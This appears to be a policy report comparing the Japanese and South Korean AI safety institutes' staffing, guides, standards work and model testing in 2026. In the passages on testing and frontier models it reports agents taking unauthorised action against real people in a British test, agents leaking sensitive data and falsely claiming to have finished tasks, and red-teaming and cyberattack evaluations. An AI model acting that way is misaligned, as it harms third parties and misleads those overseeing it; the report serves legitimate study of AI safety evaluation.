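The December guide listed seven J-AISI teams, covering strategy, frameworks, technology, practical uses, security, international work and standards. Three groups replaced them, whose Japanese titles translate as strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification (安全検証). The last title is broader than "security", but the old security team's work probably belongs there.

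Two of the three new groups have evaluation or verification in their names; none of the seven earlier teams did. The names reflect the government's wish for J-AISI to test models itself. They are weaker evidence that it has the staff to do so, because the slides omit each group's headcount. The old framework and standards teams, which worked on guidelines and certification, must also have been placed somewhere in the new structure.

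With about 30 staff in seven teams, each team averaged four or five members, some of them part-time, and losing one specialist could stop a project. Three groups of about ten should make it easier to move people between tasks and to cover for someone who returns to a ministry or company.

### Borrowed staff

Borrowing staff is the quickest way for either institute to grow. A ministry can transfer an official within a few months, and IPA can assign one of its own employees to J-AISI without advertising a job. Someone who already knows how the host agency handles contracts and travel can start work sooner than an outsider.

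Staff on loan connect an institute with the people who have to use its results. Hiramoto said that J-AISI first relied mainly on technology and security ministries for policy, and on specialists from companies, public agencies and national laboratories for technical matters. It later began to seek people from ministries and companies that use AI. An official from the health ministry, for instance, could help write a test for medical AI and then explain it to colleagues who regulate hospitals.

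In return, J-AISI offers to train companies' employees alongside specialists from other organisations and to share recent information that is not confidential. Companies can propose improvements to Japan's AI infrastructure, and J-AISI gives priority to their requests for seminar speakers. Full-time secondees go back to their employer one day a month to report and find out what it needs.

That monthly visit is useful, but it is also the clearest source of divided loyalty. J-AISI wants practical knowledge from companies, some of which may sell the systems it evaluates or bid for its contracts. The bidding rule prevents a company from competing for a project that its own employee handles. But in an office of 30 people, the employee can still hear about other projects, and the company could learn from a chance remark what J-AISI plans to buy next.

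There is no public evidence that this has happened, and confidentiality rules apply to everyone on loan. J-AISI could reduce the risk further by keeping staff loaned by AI developers or likely contractors out of discussions about future purchases. But each restriction makes those staff less useful, and J-AISI has so few people that it may have nobody else to ask.

Concurrent posts work well in ordinary weeks but could fail in an emergency, when both employers may need the same people at once. Some of J-AISI's staff have also worked in IPA's Security Center. If attackers used a new AI model to break into Japanese companies, the center would want its experts to help the victims, while J-AISI would want them to study the model.

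Turnover is a more certain drawback. If all 13 officials arrived on loans of one or two years, J-AISI would have to replace about 7 to 13 of them every year. J-AISI intends some turnover, since it promotes itself to applicants as a step towards their next job. Japan as a whole may gain when staff leave, even though J-AISI loses their experience.

Judging by their listed duties, the 13 officials on loan would add little testing experience. Three would handle management, one would work with foreign institutes, and five would write industry guidelines, manage data quality and study certification. Three more would work on security and national defence, and the last would survey how people develop and use AI. The security posts could involve some technical work, but no post is specifically for running model evaluations.

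The Cabinet Office was looking for mid-level and junior officials to handle accounts and meetings with ministries, work that would waste researchers' skills. The plan makes sense if it frees J-AISI's own researchers to test models, and if J-AISI can hire and keep enough of them. One-off funding makes permanent appointments difficult, so the hired researchers may leave almost as quickly as the borrowed officials.

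Frequent departures are especially damaging in model testing because testers get better at spotting faults in their own tests with each model they test. Someone on loan for two years might spend the first six months learning the work and the last few preparing to leave. Written records and an overlap between the old tester and the new one would help, but the overlap requires paying two people for one post.

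South Korea can avoid some of this by building its evaluation office around permanent ETRI researchers, but the office would still be vulnerable to resignations while it is so small. If one of six testers resigns, another has to spend time training the replacement instead of testing the next model.

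## What the institutes produce, and how far it reflects their hosts

J-AISI mostly publishes guidance for companies, while Korea AISI mostly tests AI systems. J-AISI keeps a dated list of its publications, so its work is fairly easy to count. The fullest account of Korea AISI's evaluations is a November 2026 interview with its director, so the Korean numbers below are minimums. Revised editions do not count as new items.

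| Kind of output | J-AISI | Korea AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Guides and manuals | About 8 | None identified |
| Standards | Part in drafting 3 Japanese standards | None identified |
| Software | 1 testing tool, with datasets | 1 evaluation platform |
| Research and reference documents | About 10 | 1 risk map |
| Evaluations of particular systems | 1 of its own and a part in 2 joint exercises | At least 3, plus joint agent tests |

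Seven of the eight Japanese guides cover evaluation, red teaming, data quality, healthcare, AI incidents and the job of chief AI officer, which has both a guidebook and a manual. The eighth is a short introduction to the guides on evaluation and red teaming. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the chief AI officer guides deal with how a company organises itself and leave out the technical details of models. The reference documents include a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems and a survey of how well suppliers explain their products to users.

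### From a guide to a test

J-AISI's main publication is its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, first issued in September 2024 for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The guide defines a safe system as one that is fair, does not cause physical, psychological or economic harm, protects personal data, can withstand attacks, and lets people check how it works. J-AISI (2026) presents this as broader than computer security, because an AI system can do damage even when nobody has broken into it.

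The guide turns the definition into a list of things to check, with examples and advice on who should do the checking and when (J-AISI, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要*, 2026). In March 2025 J-AISI added material on systems that handle images and sound as well as text. In July 2026 it revised the guide again because AI agents had become common, according to its page on the guide. Two revisions in less than two years is quick for a public body, but the guide gave companies no advice on agents until agents were already widespread.

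A companion guide explains red teaming. Its 2025 edition includes a worked example in which J-AISI attacked a prototype that searches documents and uses what it finds to answer questions. The example follows the whole exercise, from imagining what could go wrong to writing the final report. According to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), it covers only text, so attacks that use images or sound need separate treatment.

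A company that read both guides still had to write its own test questions, which took specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. J-AISI saw this as an obstacle and in September 2025 released a free tool, the AI safety evaluation environment. The tool comes with its source code and with test items and datasets based on the guides. Companies can use it as it is or adapt it to their own products. J-AISI also uses it abroad to show other institutes what Japan means by AI safety.

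A dataset from the National Institute of Informatics (NII), one of J-AISI's partners, includes a test of the principle that AI should not cause physical harm. Under this principle, a chatbot should not help one person hurt another, so one question in the dataset asks for methods of torture. The supplied answer is a refusal, on the ground that the question is about hurting people. A tester puts this and other questions to a chatbot and compares its replies with the supplied answers to get a score.

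The dataset has 1,800 question-and-answer pairs, all written by hand, according to Sekine (2025), who worked on it at NII and is now also a deputy director of J-AISI. Developers can use 1,464 of them to improve a model. The other 336 are for testing, with six in each of 56 categories. Some deal with problems especially familiar in Japan, such as discrimination based on family origin, or phone scams in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble.

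Training on such questions can visibly change a model's answers. When NII's researchers asked an early Japanese model for cruel ways to kill someone, it listed ten. After they trained it with 244 safety examples, it refused. With 900 examples, it refused and explained why.

A good score is limited evidence of safety. With six questions in a category, one bad answer lowers that category's score by about 17 percentage points. NII published the dataset in September 2024, so the test questions may be in a newer model's training data. The writers wanted answers to be useful wherever possible without doing harm, so refusing every question is not the aim. For example, a student asking about torture in a history lesson should get some help, but a scoring program may not reliably distinguish a sensible answer from a dangerous one.

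Companies have a say in how J-AISI's tool develops. In October 2025 it set up a task force of about ten businesses, including the telecoms group NTT and the language-model developer SB Intuitions, to compare the tool with the problems they met in their own work. According to J-AISI's summary of the task force's report, careless development could harm users and damage a company's reputation, while excessive caution could produce AI that is safe but that nobody wants or that costs too much to sell. This concern is reasonable, and companies know better than officials which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their products can pass cheaply.

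J-AISI relies on outsiders for some of its testing too. *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025) describes joint tests by the international network of institutes on languages and cybersecurity. Only two of the seven authors listed J-AISI as an affiliation, and both also listed another organisation. The other five came from the security start-up SherLOCK, the University of Tokyo and NII.

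J-AISI is now building a larger set of tests, called JAI-Trust, with companies and researchers across Japan. Eight groups cover bias, risks from conversations with AI, false information, particular fields of use, jailbreaks, information leaks, agents and security. Nearly 500 people attended a public event about the project in May 2026. Its scale suggests that it could produce a common Japanese benchmark, though so many participants may take a long time to agree on one.

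### Standards and industry working groups in Japan

J-AISI takes part in SC 42, the AI committee shared by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It does so because its own guides have no force outside Japan, while a foreign customer may accept an international standard. Members of J-AISI's standards team serve as secretaries for the Japanese side of the committee and some of its working groups, and coordinate the review of drafts on which Japan has to vote.

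They also help turn international standards into Japanese ones. After work on JIS Q 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, team members chaired the committees that drafted JIS Q 42005, on assessing an AI system's effects on people, and JIS Q 42006, on requirements for the bodies that audit AI management. Each committee met six times. Most companies won't use a standard until there is a Japanese text.

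A standard is more useful if someone can check whether a product meets it, a process called conformity assessment. SC 42 is developing a general framework for such checks, ISO/IEC 42007, and J-AISI's staff support the Japanese side of the group working on it. J-AISI is also studying a joint certification scheme for AI and has discussed it with standards and accreditation bodies in Britain, France and Germany and with the people writing standards for the EU's AI law. The status report describes the aim as a "winning scenario for Japan", so the work is partly about trade. If Europe accepted a Japanese certificate, a robot maker could avoid paying for the same tests twice.

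J-AISI tries out its ideas in industry working groups, which it set up in March 2025. More than 30 organisations joined the four groups, which cover robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. The robotics group has made a promotional video and shown its work at an international robot exhibition.

The healthcare group's most useful product so far is a guide to evaluating medical AI, which J-AISI published in April 2026. Two employees of Ubie, a start-up whose AI questions patients about their symptoms, presented the guide at a Tokyo Foundation seminar that June (Inoue and Kazama 2026, *AISI『ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド』の策定とその意義*). One leads the company's AI work, and the other handles its dealings with government. They know how such a system fails in practice, but they also work for a company the guide covers.

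On 6 October 2026 J-AISI updated its plan for the working groups, adding education and AI that uses geographical data, which brought the number of groups to six. The risks listed for schools include pupils becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot and letting it think for them. These risks are real but very different from the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, and every new field gives J-AISI's roughly 30 staff more to organise.

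### Evaluations in South Korea

Korea AISI has done more testing of particular systems at home. In the November interview, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the government's project to develop Korean foundation models, and had taken part in assessments at the internet company Kakao and at the National Assembly before each began using AI. Kim said the institute's main achievement in its first two years was this ability to look for risks before a system goes into service.

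These three evaluations are more direct than anything J-AISI has reported doing for a Japanese company. An outside tester may find weaknesses that a company testing itself with a guide would overlook or prefer to ignore. However, Kim gave no results, and "taken part" could mean anything from running the tests to advising whoever ran them, so it is unclear how demanding the institute's work was.

Kim argues for testing at home mainly because the same model can score differently on safety in Korean than in English, so a good result abroad does not establish that it is safe for Korean users. NII's researchers wrote questions about Japanese frauds and forms of discrimination for a similar reason. Large developers have less reason than a national institute to look for these problems, because Korean and Japanese users are a small part of their market.

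Agents need a different kind of test because they take actions as well as answer questions. Korea AISI worked with a research body in Singapore on how to evaluate agents' safety. Kim said testers have to put an agent in a simulated environment, give it tools, and watch it carry out a whole task. In a cyberattack test, for example, the agent would find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target. Separate security questions might miss an agent that can do each step only fairly well but keeps trying until the attack succeeds.

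정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited the institute in Pangyo and saw staff demonstrate a platform for evaluating models. Staff there test Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, threatening national security and acting on their own as agents.

Some of the institute's knowledge of these risks comes from the United States. In August 2025 it joined a workshop in Livermore, California, on how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants practised red teaming and discussed benchmarks, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 소식] 미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025). Eleven Americans came to Pangyo for a follow-up in January 2026 and heard about the institute's risk map, a method for identifying and organising new risks, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국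 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

The institute also helps companies directly. In February 2026 it held a three-day workshop on AI security with the American research organisations RAND and MITRE. About 60 people from 17 companies and four other bodies attended, according to ZDNet Korea. On the second day, companies that had signed up in advance could review their own systems with the American experts and decide what to fix first. The experts planned to visit Korean security start-ups on the last day.

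The Korean institute's longer-term link with industry is the AI Safety Consortium, which began alongside it in November 2024. Korea AISI's *Collaboration* describes small, detailed projects in which companies, universities and research bodies work together. The institute wants to use their findings when it advises the government and discusses safety rules abroad. The consortium resembles Japan's working groups, though the Korean description puts more emphasis on research and less on writing guidance.

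Korea AISI could move closer to J-AISI's approach as demand grows. Kim said his institute cannot do every safety evaluation. Testing whether a model helps someone make a dangerous chemical takes different skills from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted, so he wants specialist companies to handle separate fields. He has also asked the government for a test site, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. The institute would then spend more time supporting other testers.

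On 12 November the institute and MSIT launched a group of 80 members of the public who report errors and dangerous behaviour in AI. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. It plans to open a website where anyone can submit reports, no earlier than early 2027. The reports could reveal problems that testers did not think to look for, but the institute has to check each one, and its evaluation office is very small.

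### The AI testing standard from ETRI

South Korea's best-known recent contribution to AI safety standards is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which did not come from Korea AISI. This technical specification (TS), a step short of a full international standard, adapts existing software testing rules to AI systems. ISO and IEC issued it in November 2025, and ETRI calls it the first major AI testing standard led by South Korea.

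The document describes several kinds of test that ordinary software rarely needs. Testers check the training data as well as the model. They look for unfair results for particular groups, try to mislead the model with specially designed inputs, and keep checking after release in case its performance declines as the world changes. They focus most on whatever poses the greatest risk.

Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher in ETRI's standards section in Daejeon, proposed the work and edited it with Stuart Reid, technical director of a testing company that began as an ETRI start-up. The work took more than five years and grew out of two projects on evaluating AI in medical devices, the first of which began in September 2020, four years before Korea AISI opened. ETRI's announcement credits the standards section and the testing company and does not mention the safety institute.

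The section is working on further documents, including a standard for AI red teaming due in December 2027. Korea AISI runs such tests, so it will probably use the standard and may contribute to it. But Jeon is again the editor, so the institute should not get credit for the standard just because the institute is part of ETRI.

### The joint workshop of October 2026

Thirty researchers and engineers from J-AISI and Korea AISI attended the institutes' first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. J-AISI announced the workshop a week later. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reporting on the announcement, said the aim was to build closer ties and a basis for sharing information regularly.

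The agenda reflected the difference in their work. On the first day, Korea AISI presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems, while J-AISI focused on its industry groups for healthcare, robotics, conformity assessment and data. On the second day, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, and Korea AISI described red teaming with inputs other than text. The two institutes also discussed how to evaluate AI across languages and cultures.

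They have good reasons to work together on that last subject. Both are small and need tests in languages other than English, and each could check whether a weakness found in one language also appears in the other. The Korean work on images and sound also covers a gap in J-AISI's red-teaming example. But the notice mentioned no signed agreement or plan for a joint project. The institutes had already met through the international network, so the workshop went beyond diplomatic contact, but it was not yet a shared testing programme.

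### Did the hosts shape this work?

The hosts may explain the difference. J-AISI writes guidebooks, as IPA had done for years alongside its skill standards. Korea AISI runs tests and joint projects, and its host, ETRI, carries out research projects with industry. IPA's influence also shows in details such as the publication of J-AISI's survey on explaining AI in an IPA series, Technical Watch.

This resemblance is weak evidence that the hosts influenced the institutes. Both governments had some idea of what they wanted before they chose a host, and they would naturally have looked for one that suited the work. The institutes would then resemble their hosts even if the hosts had no influence.

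Standards are a better test of whether the institutes take on their hosts' habits. ETRI has decades of experience with standards, but its own standards section does that work rather than Korea AISI. J-AISI, by contrast, has had its own standards team. ETRI may still have influenced Korea AISI, because its standards section left the institute little reason to start another. But that division of labour would make the institute less like its host.

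Many Japanese bodies besides IPA also write guides. J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) notes that the country promotes AI safety mainly through "soft law", especially guidelines. It lists a dozen guidelines and similar documents from other public bodies, on subjects including schools, farming, medical data and defence. Industry groups write them too. Before presenting J-AISI's healthcare guide, one of the two Ubie employees had led the writing of a generative AI guide for an alliance of digital health companies. So J-AISI would probably have produced guides inside almost any Japanese agency.

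J-AISI's provisional duties in February 2024 already concerned standards and methods of evaluation. When officials and J-AISI staff travelled to the Seoul summit that May, other countries mostly asked what the institute would do next. The delegation suggested developing standards and tools but stressed that nothing was settled, according to 内閣府. This shows that the ministries shared the plan little more than three months after the launch, although the delegation included people from IPA, so its answer does not completely separate the ministries' wishes from the host's.

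Changes in J-AISI's work since then are stronger evidence, because its host has stayed the same. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office told J-AISI's industry partners that it expected the institute to move from writing guidelines to building "yardsticks", meaning tools and benchmarks, and to pay more attention to security. It presented this alongside the ¥8.8 billion in new funding. J-AISI is now expanding its benchmarks and has published a test of whether models can write code for cyberattacks. This shift should have been much harder if IPA's habits had determined what J-AISI could do.

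The new mandate and money cannot fully explain J-AISI's move towards testing. The institute released its evaluation tool in September 2025 and started the benchmark project in October, before the cabinet adopted the plan to strengthen it. Writing the guides may have led its staff towards tests by showing them how hard companies found the guides to apply. J-AISI kept publishing guides after the money arrived, so its new work has added to the old work more than replaced it.

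Small staff is a less convincing explanation. A few people can write a guide without much computing power, which fits J-AISI. But about 30 Korea AISI researchers attended the January workshop in Pangyo, so the institutes seem to be similar in size. Korea AISI still tests models, with only six people assigned to the work. Size limits how much work either institute can do, but it does not determine what kind they choose. The mix of skills matters more, and J-AISI's borrowed officials and part-time specialists are better suited to drafting guidance than to running long tests.

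Comparing the two countries provides less evidence about the effect of their laws. Japan relies on voluntary measures, so its companies need guides to good practice, but South Korean companies, which have legal duties under the AI Basic Act, might want guidance even more. Korea AISI's tests do not depend on those duties, and it could have tested the same systems under a voluntary law. Kim stressed that his institute neither approves nor blocks products, and that companies and the government decide what to do with its findings.

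Both institutes also want to help domestic companies. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* includes commitments to make Korean AI companies more competitive and help them expand abroad, and Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies need not repeat the tests. J-AISI has much the same hopes for certification. This shared aim alone cannot explain why the institutes do different things, but companies in the two countries may need different kinds of help.

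The Japanese government's main worry is that too few people use AI. According to the Cabinet Office's March slides, 27 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI in 2024, compared with 81 percent in China, and Japanese companies are more anxious about its risks than American or German ones. Guides can reassure a nervous company that it is acting responsibly. The South Korean government, meanwhile, was paying for new domestic models and needed someone to test them. This difference in industrial policy explains more of the pattern than the habits of IPA and ETRI do, although no document shows either government reasoning in quite this way.

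The strongest evidence of IPA's influence is J-AISI's work on data quality. J-AISI has published a guidebook on the subject and devoted one of its four original industry groups to it. The secretariat started out in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center under Hiramoto, who had a background in data strategy. J-AISI justifies the work by citing the national AI guidelines for businesses, which tell developers to check their training data, so it might have taken up the subject anyway. But the amount of attention it gives to data seems to result from its place within IPA and Hiramoto's management. Data quality was still part of the plan in October 2026, when Hiramoto was no longer secretary-general but remained a deputy director.

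## Testing frontier models: access, computing power and speed in 2026

Neither institute was fully equipped to test frontier models in 2026. Korea AISI had testers and a record of evaluations, but it had little hardware and no guaranteed access to foreign models before release. J-AISI had new funding and an agreement with Anthropic, but in April it could not yet evaluate models itself. Some of this is due to the host agencies, but access to the most advanced models depends mainly on American companies and the American government.

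### What a frontier test needs

In spring 2026, Britain's institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. The testers put it in a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. One version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

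Anthropic had to give the institute access, because only selected organisations could use the model. An institute can test a model without the developer's help if the public can download it or buy access to it. The institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

Such a test also takes a lot of computing power. In the British simulation, a model could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the testers repeated the attack ten times for each version.

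Testers also need an isolated environment so that attacks cannot reach real targets. In July 2026, agents with open internet access in a British test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Skilled staff have to build the simulation and judge whether a failure comes from the model or the test. The institute also has to be free to publish its results so that outsiders can use and check them.

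| What a test needs | J-AISI | Korea AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from developers | Memorandum with Anthropic, with no early access among its listed terms | Agreements with three developers, with no early access among their reported terms |
| Computing power | Included in new funding, amount unknown | Five servers, two of them rented |
| Isolated environment | Dedicated test facility in preparation | Requested from the government |
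| Skilled testers | Unable to evaluate models itself in April 2026 | Six in September 2026 |
| Freedom to publish | Little tried for frontier models | Results published unless the company objects |

### South Korea's servers

Korea AISI uses five servers fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. It rents two of the servers from a private cloud company. The office of the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon said this was too little to fully test models with trillions of parameters, or models without safeguards, 김 reported in September. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Storing a trillion of them takes a terabyte of memory even at one byte each, and running the model takes more.

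Lee's office has a good case when the institute has to run the model on its own machines, as it does with a downloaded model. Its case is weaker for a commercial model such as Claude, which runs on its developer's computers while the tester sends it tasks over the internet. But the tester still has to run the simulated network and pay to use the model. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 in November that tests of agents cost more than older tests because the tasks are longer and testers have to repeat them.

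The South Korean government has far more GPUs for companies that build models than for its AI safety institute. *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발* (서, 2026) reports that in July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government was supplying 753 advanced chips to each company in its project to develop Korean foundation models, and that with about 10,000 they could match Mythos. A GPU server commonly holds eight chips, so the institute may have about 40. Training a model takes much more computing power than testing one, but a tenth of one company's allocation would nearly triple the institute's supply.

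Although ETRI has its own laboratory for AI computing, it has not met all the needs of the institute it hosts, which still rents servers from outside. ETRI may have had no suitable machines to spare, or renting may have been quicker than buying.

Kim has requested a shielded test site for Korean companies, which the institute would equip with computers and testing tools. The site would have no outside connection, so companies could test a dangerous agent there without it damaging anyone else's systems.

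The site would be less useful for testing the leading American models. To run a model inside a sealed building, testers need its weights, the file that holds all its parameters, and developers such as Anthropic guard those closely. Testers could connect to the developer's servers instead, but then the building would no longer be sealed. The site is therefore best suited to Korean models and models anyone can download, unless a foreign developer agrees to bring its model in.

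### Korean access to foreign models

Kim said the institute still had to work out how to get access to models. Companies do not invite it to test a model just because it wants to, he said, so South Korea has to secure access through diplomacy and rules while improving its testing.

The institute already had links with three leading developers. MSIT signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in April 2026 that led to talks on safety frameworks and testing methods. On 17 June the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. They agreed to share methods for evaluating high-risk uses and to jointly test OpenAI's models using the institute's Korean-language benchmarks. The next day MSIT signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers red teaming of agents, misuse in Korean, and the exchange of information about cyber threats, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

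These terms are useful, especially the tests in Korean, which the developers have less reason to run themselves. But none of the reported terms gives the institute a right to test a model before release. Kim was still asking for that right five months later, so the agreements evidently did not grant it.

The institute was able to sign an agreement with OpenAI even though it is part of ETRI, at a ceremony in ETRI's Seoul office. The ministry handled the other two agreements. A legally separate institute might have signed all three itself, but it would still have relied on the same companies to cooperate voluntarily.

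Rules could give South Korea more leverage than memorandums do. The government could, for instance, require an outside test before a developer offers a powerful model to Korean users. A developer might cooperate to keep its Korean customers, or it might delay the Korean release because the market is a small part of its business. Such a rule would also have done little about Mythos, which Anthropic did not put on general sale.

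### South Korea's decision to publish results

Korea AISI kept most of its test results private for its first year and a half. One exception was its evaluation of Kakao's model Kanana, which it announced with a Korean telecoms standards association. In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026, with what the tests covered but no detailed data.

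The list shows much more testing than the three evaluations Kim mentioned in November. It averages more than two and a half models a month. If the evaluation office was then about as small as in September, most of these tests must have been fairly quick or largely automatic. They were probably not comparable with Britain's work on Mythos.

The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June. It and Singapore's safety institute had tested whether AI agents leak data while doing ordinary work. Some agents looked up sensitive information or passed it on when they should not have, though nobody had asked them to do anything harmful. Agents that did their tasks well were not necessarily careful with data. Some also claimed to have finished a job when they had not used the tools it required.

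These findings are useful to anyone designing an agent, but the report identified the models only as A, B and C, so a hospital choosing between two products could not use it to avoid the one that leaks. Kim said the institute would publish as much as possible in future unless the company refused, and that it might leave out names at a company's request.

That is an improvement, but the companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. The institute will also find it hard to insist, because it depends on the same companies for access, and a developer that expects an embarrassing report may not offer its next model for testing.

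이 reported that people in the industry had another explanation for the earlier secrecy. They thought the institute was reluctant to show how far Korean models, including those from the government's own project, lagged behind foreign ones. If they were right, the pressure came more from MSIT's industrial policy than from ETRI. Some poor results came out at the parliamentary audit in October, four months after the policy changed.

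### Japan's plan to test models itself

In its status report for 2025, published in March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) said it aimed to evaluate models in house. It intended to build an environment for third-party evaluation and use it to find out how people could misuse frontier models. J-AISI also noted that the British and American institutes were evaluating models with companies, and said Japan needed to explore similar cooperation.

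A week later the Cabinet Office said that J-AISI was unable to evaluate models in general, and was not checking them for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) or for attempts to steer people's opinions. Institutes abroad already had dedicated test facilities and computing power.

The roadmap in the same plan begins with building a test environment and moves on to evaluations by fiscal 2028. J-AISI would test whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright, starting with language models and later covering agents and robots. The new funding covers computing resources and a test facility, but the plan does not specify how many machines J-AISI would get.

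J-AISI's memorandum with Anthropic could eventually lead to access to the company's models. The Cabinet Office expected J-AISI to evaluate new products from companies that had signed such agreements, but the terms it listed do not include access to unreleased models. In the same document, it said that the British institute had privileged access to leading models and that the American one had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-release testing.

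J-AISI has gained some practice through events abroad. In January 2026 it took part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore and brought Japanese security companies with it. Such events teach staff how attacks work, but the organisers supply the test environment, so they do not replace one in Japan.

### Mythos as a test of speed

Anthropic announced Mythos in the week before 13 April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, to look for weaknesses in software. Some experts suspected a marketing exercise and said Anthropic had not proved the model's abilities, according to ZDNet Korea's *[SW키트] 앤트로픽, '미토스' 제한적 공개 속내는…"안전 우선 vs 마케팅*. By mid-May Britain's institute had tested two versions of the model.

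Japan's Cabinet Office presented its plan for J-AISI on 7 April, within about a week of the announcement. J-AISI could not have run a test like Britain's then, even if Anthropic had offered it the model.

The Japanese government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan on 19 June. The draft highlighted the growing risk of AI cyberattacks, with models such as Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*. The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July after a public consultation. Under the plan, the government is to work with foreign agencies and AI developers to strengthen J-AISI's capabilities significantly, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

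The cabinet decision came three months after Mythos appeared, but work on the revision had already begun. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for a fuller plan by summer, and a working group discussed strengthening J-AISI in February and March, according to a discussion paper by Japan's Cabinet Office. Mythos added a more urgent reason for the revision and probably led to a stronger passage on cyberattacks. The call to expand J-AISI largely repeated a cabinet decision from December.

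The revised plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), also shows how much Japan depends on foreign models. It warns of agents that find a system's weaknesses, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves, and tells organisations to use highly capable frontier AI to find and fix those weaknesses first. It also tells Japan to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, which is difficult when so few companies make such models.

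By then the United States had shown that it could cut off access within days. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and a restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later the American government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for all customers. SBS News' *AI도 허가받아야 쓴다…'미토스'가 연 접근권 시대* (2026) reported that Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) had been about to get Mythos 5. It did not list Korea AISI among them.

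MSIT's memorandum with Anthropic came six days after the ban. Anthropic could promise to cooperate, but it could not overrule its own government.

South Korea's main response was to build its own models. On 16 July, after the United States had partly lifted the controls, President Lee Jae Myung told officials to prepare as if access to Mythos would be blocked. He compared the country's position to relying on someone else to guard your front gate, when that person might take offence, throw it open and leave. Bae promised to have a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year by training an existing model on security data. He admitted that Korean AI was not yet good enough to meet the threat, according to The Korea Times.

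The ministry was also preparing a law that would, under certain conditions, let ethical hackers look for weaknesses in companies' systems without the companies' consent. The reports of the briefing mention no new testers or servers for Korea AISI. A Korean cybersecurity model would need testing for misuse, so the policy could give the institute more work before it provides more resources.

### From decision to working capacity

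| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos announced, April 2026 | British tests of two versions | About 5 weeks |
| Mythos announced, April 2026 | Japan's draft revision, 19 June | About 10 weeks |
| Mythos announced, April 2026 | Japanese cabinet approval, 14 July | About 14 weeks |
| US ban, 12 June 2026 | South Korea's plan for its own cyber model, 16 July | 34 days |
| Takaichi's order, 19 December 2025 | J-AISI's evaluations, due by March 2029 | Up to 39 months |
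| Korea AISI's opening, 27 November 2024 | Its first listed tests, January 2025 | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Korea AISI's opening, 27 November 2024 | Its first detailed report, 15 June 2026 | About 18 months |

Both governments can make decisions within weeks or months. In Japan, turning a decision into a working test takes longer, and even the planned schedule is long. Some evaluations may begin well before the March 2029 limit, particularly if J-AISI starts with commercial models that it can test with little equipment of its own.

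In February 2026 Britain's institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the tasks would become about nine times as long in the 15 months between Takaichi's order and the end of March 2027, when the work under J-AISI's current funding is due to finish. The trend may not hold, but the tests in a facility designed around the models of late 2025 would probably be too easy for the first models it has to test.

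Mythos went through three versions in about five months, from the Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September. An institute that took a year to arrange access, buy computers and write a test would report on a model that its developer had already replaced. The test could still reveal a lasting weakness, but it would come too late to affect that model's release.

In South Korea, the delay was in publishing results. Korea AISI was testing models within about two months of opening, but outsiders waited about another 16 months for detailed results. It may have warned developers or MSIT privately in the meantime, but companies that used the models would not have seen those warnings or been able to act on them.

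### Which delays the hosts caused

Of J-AISI's delays, its late start on testing is the one most plausibly due to its host, IPA. Korea AISI began testing in January 2025, before it had done most of its planned hiring, so it probably relied on ETRI researchers and people on loan. IPA had no comparable group of AI researchers to lend. Lack of money cannot fully explain the delay, because Korea AISI tested models on a modest budget.

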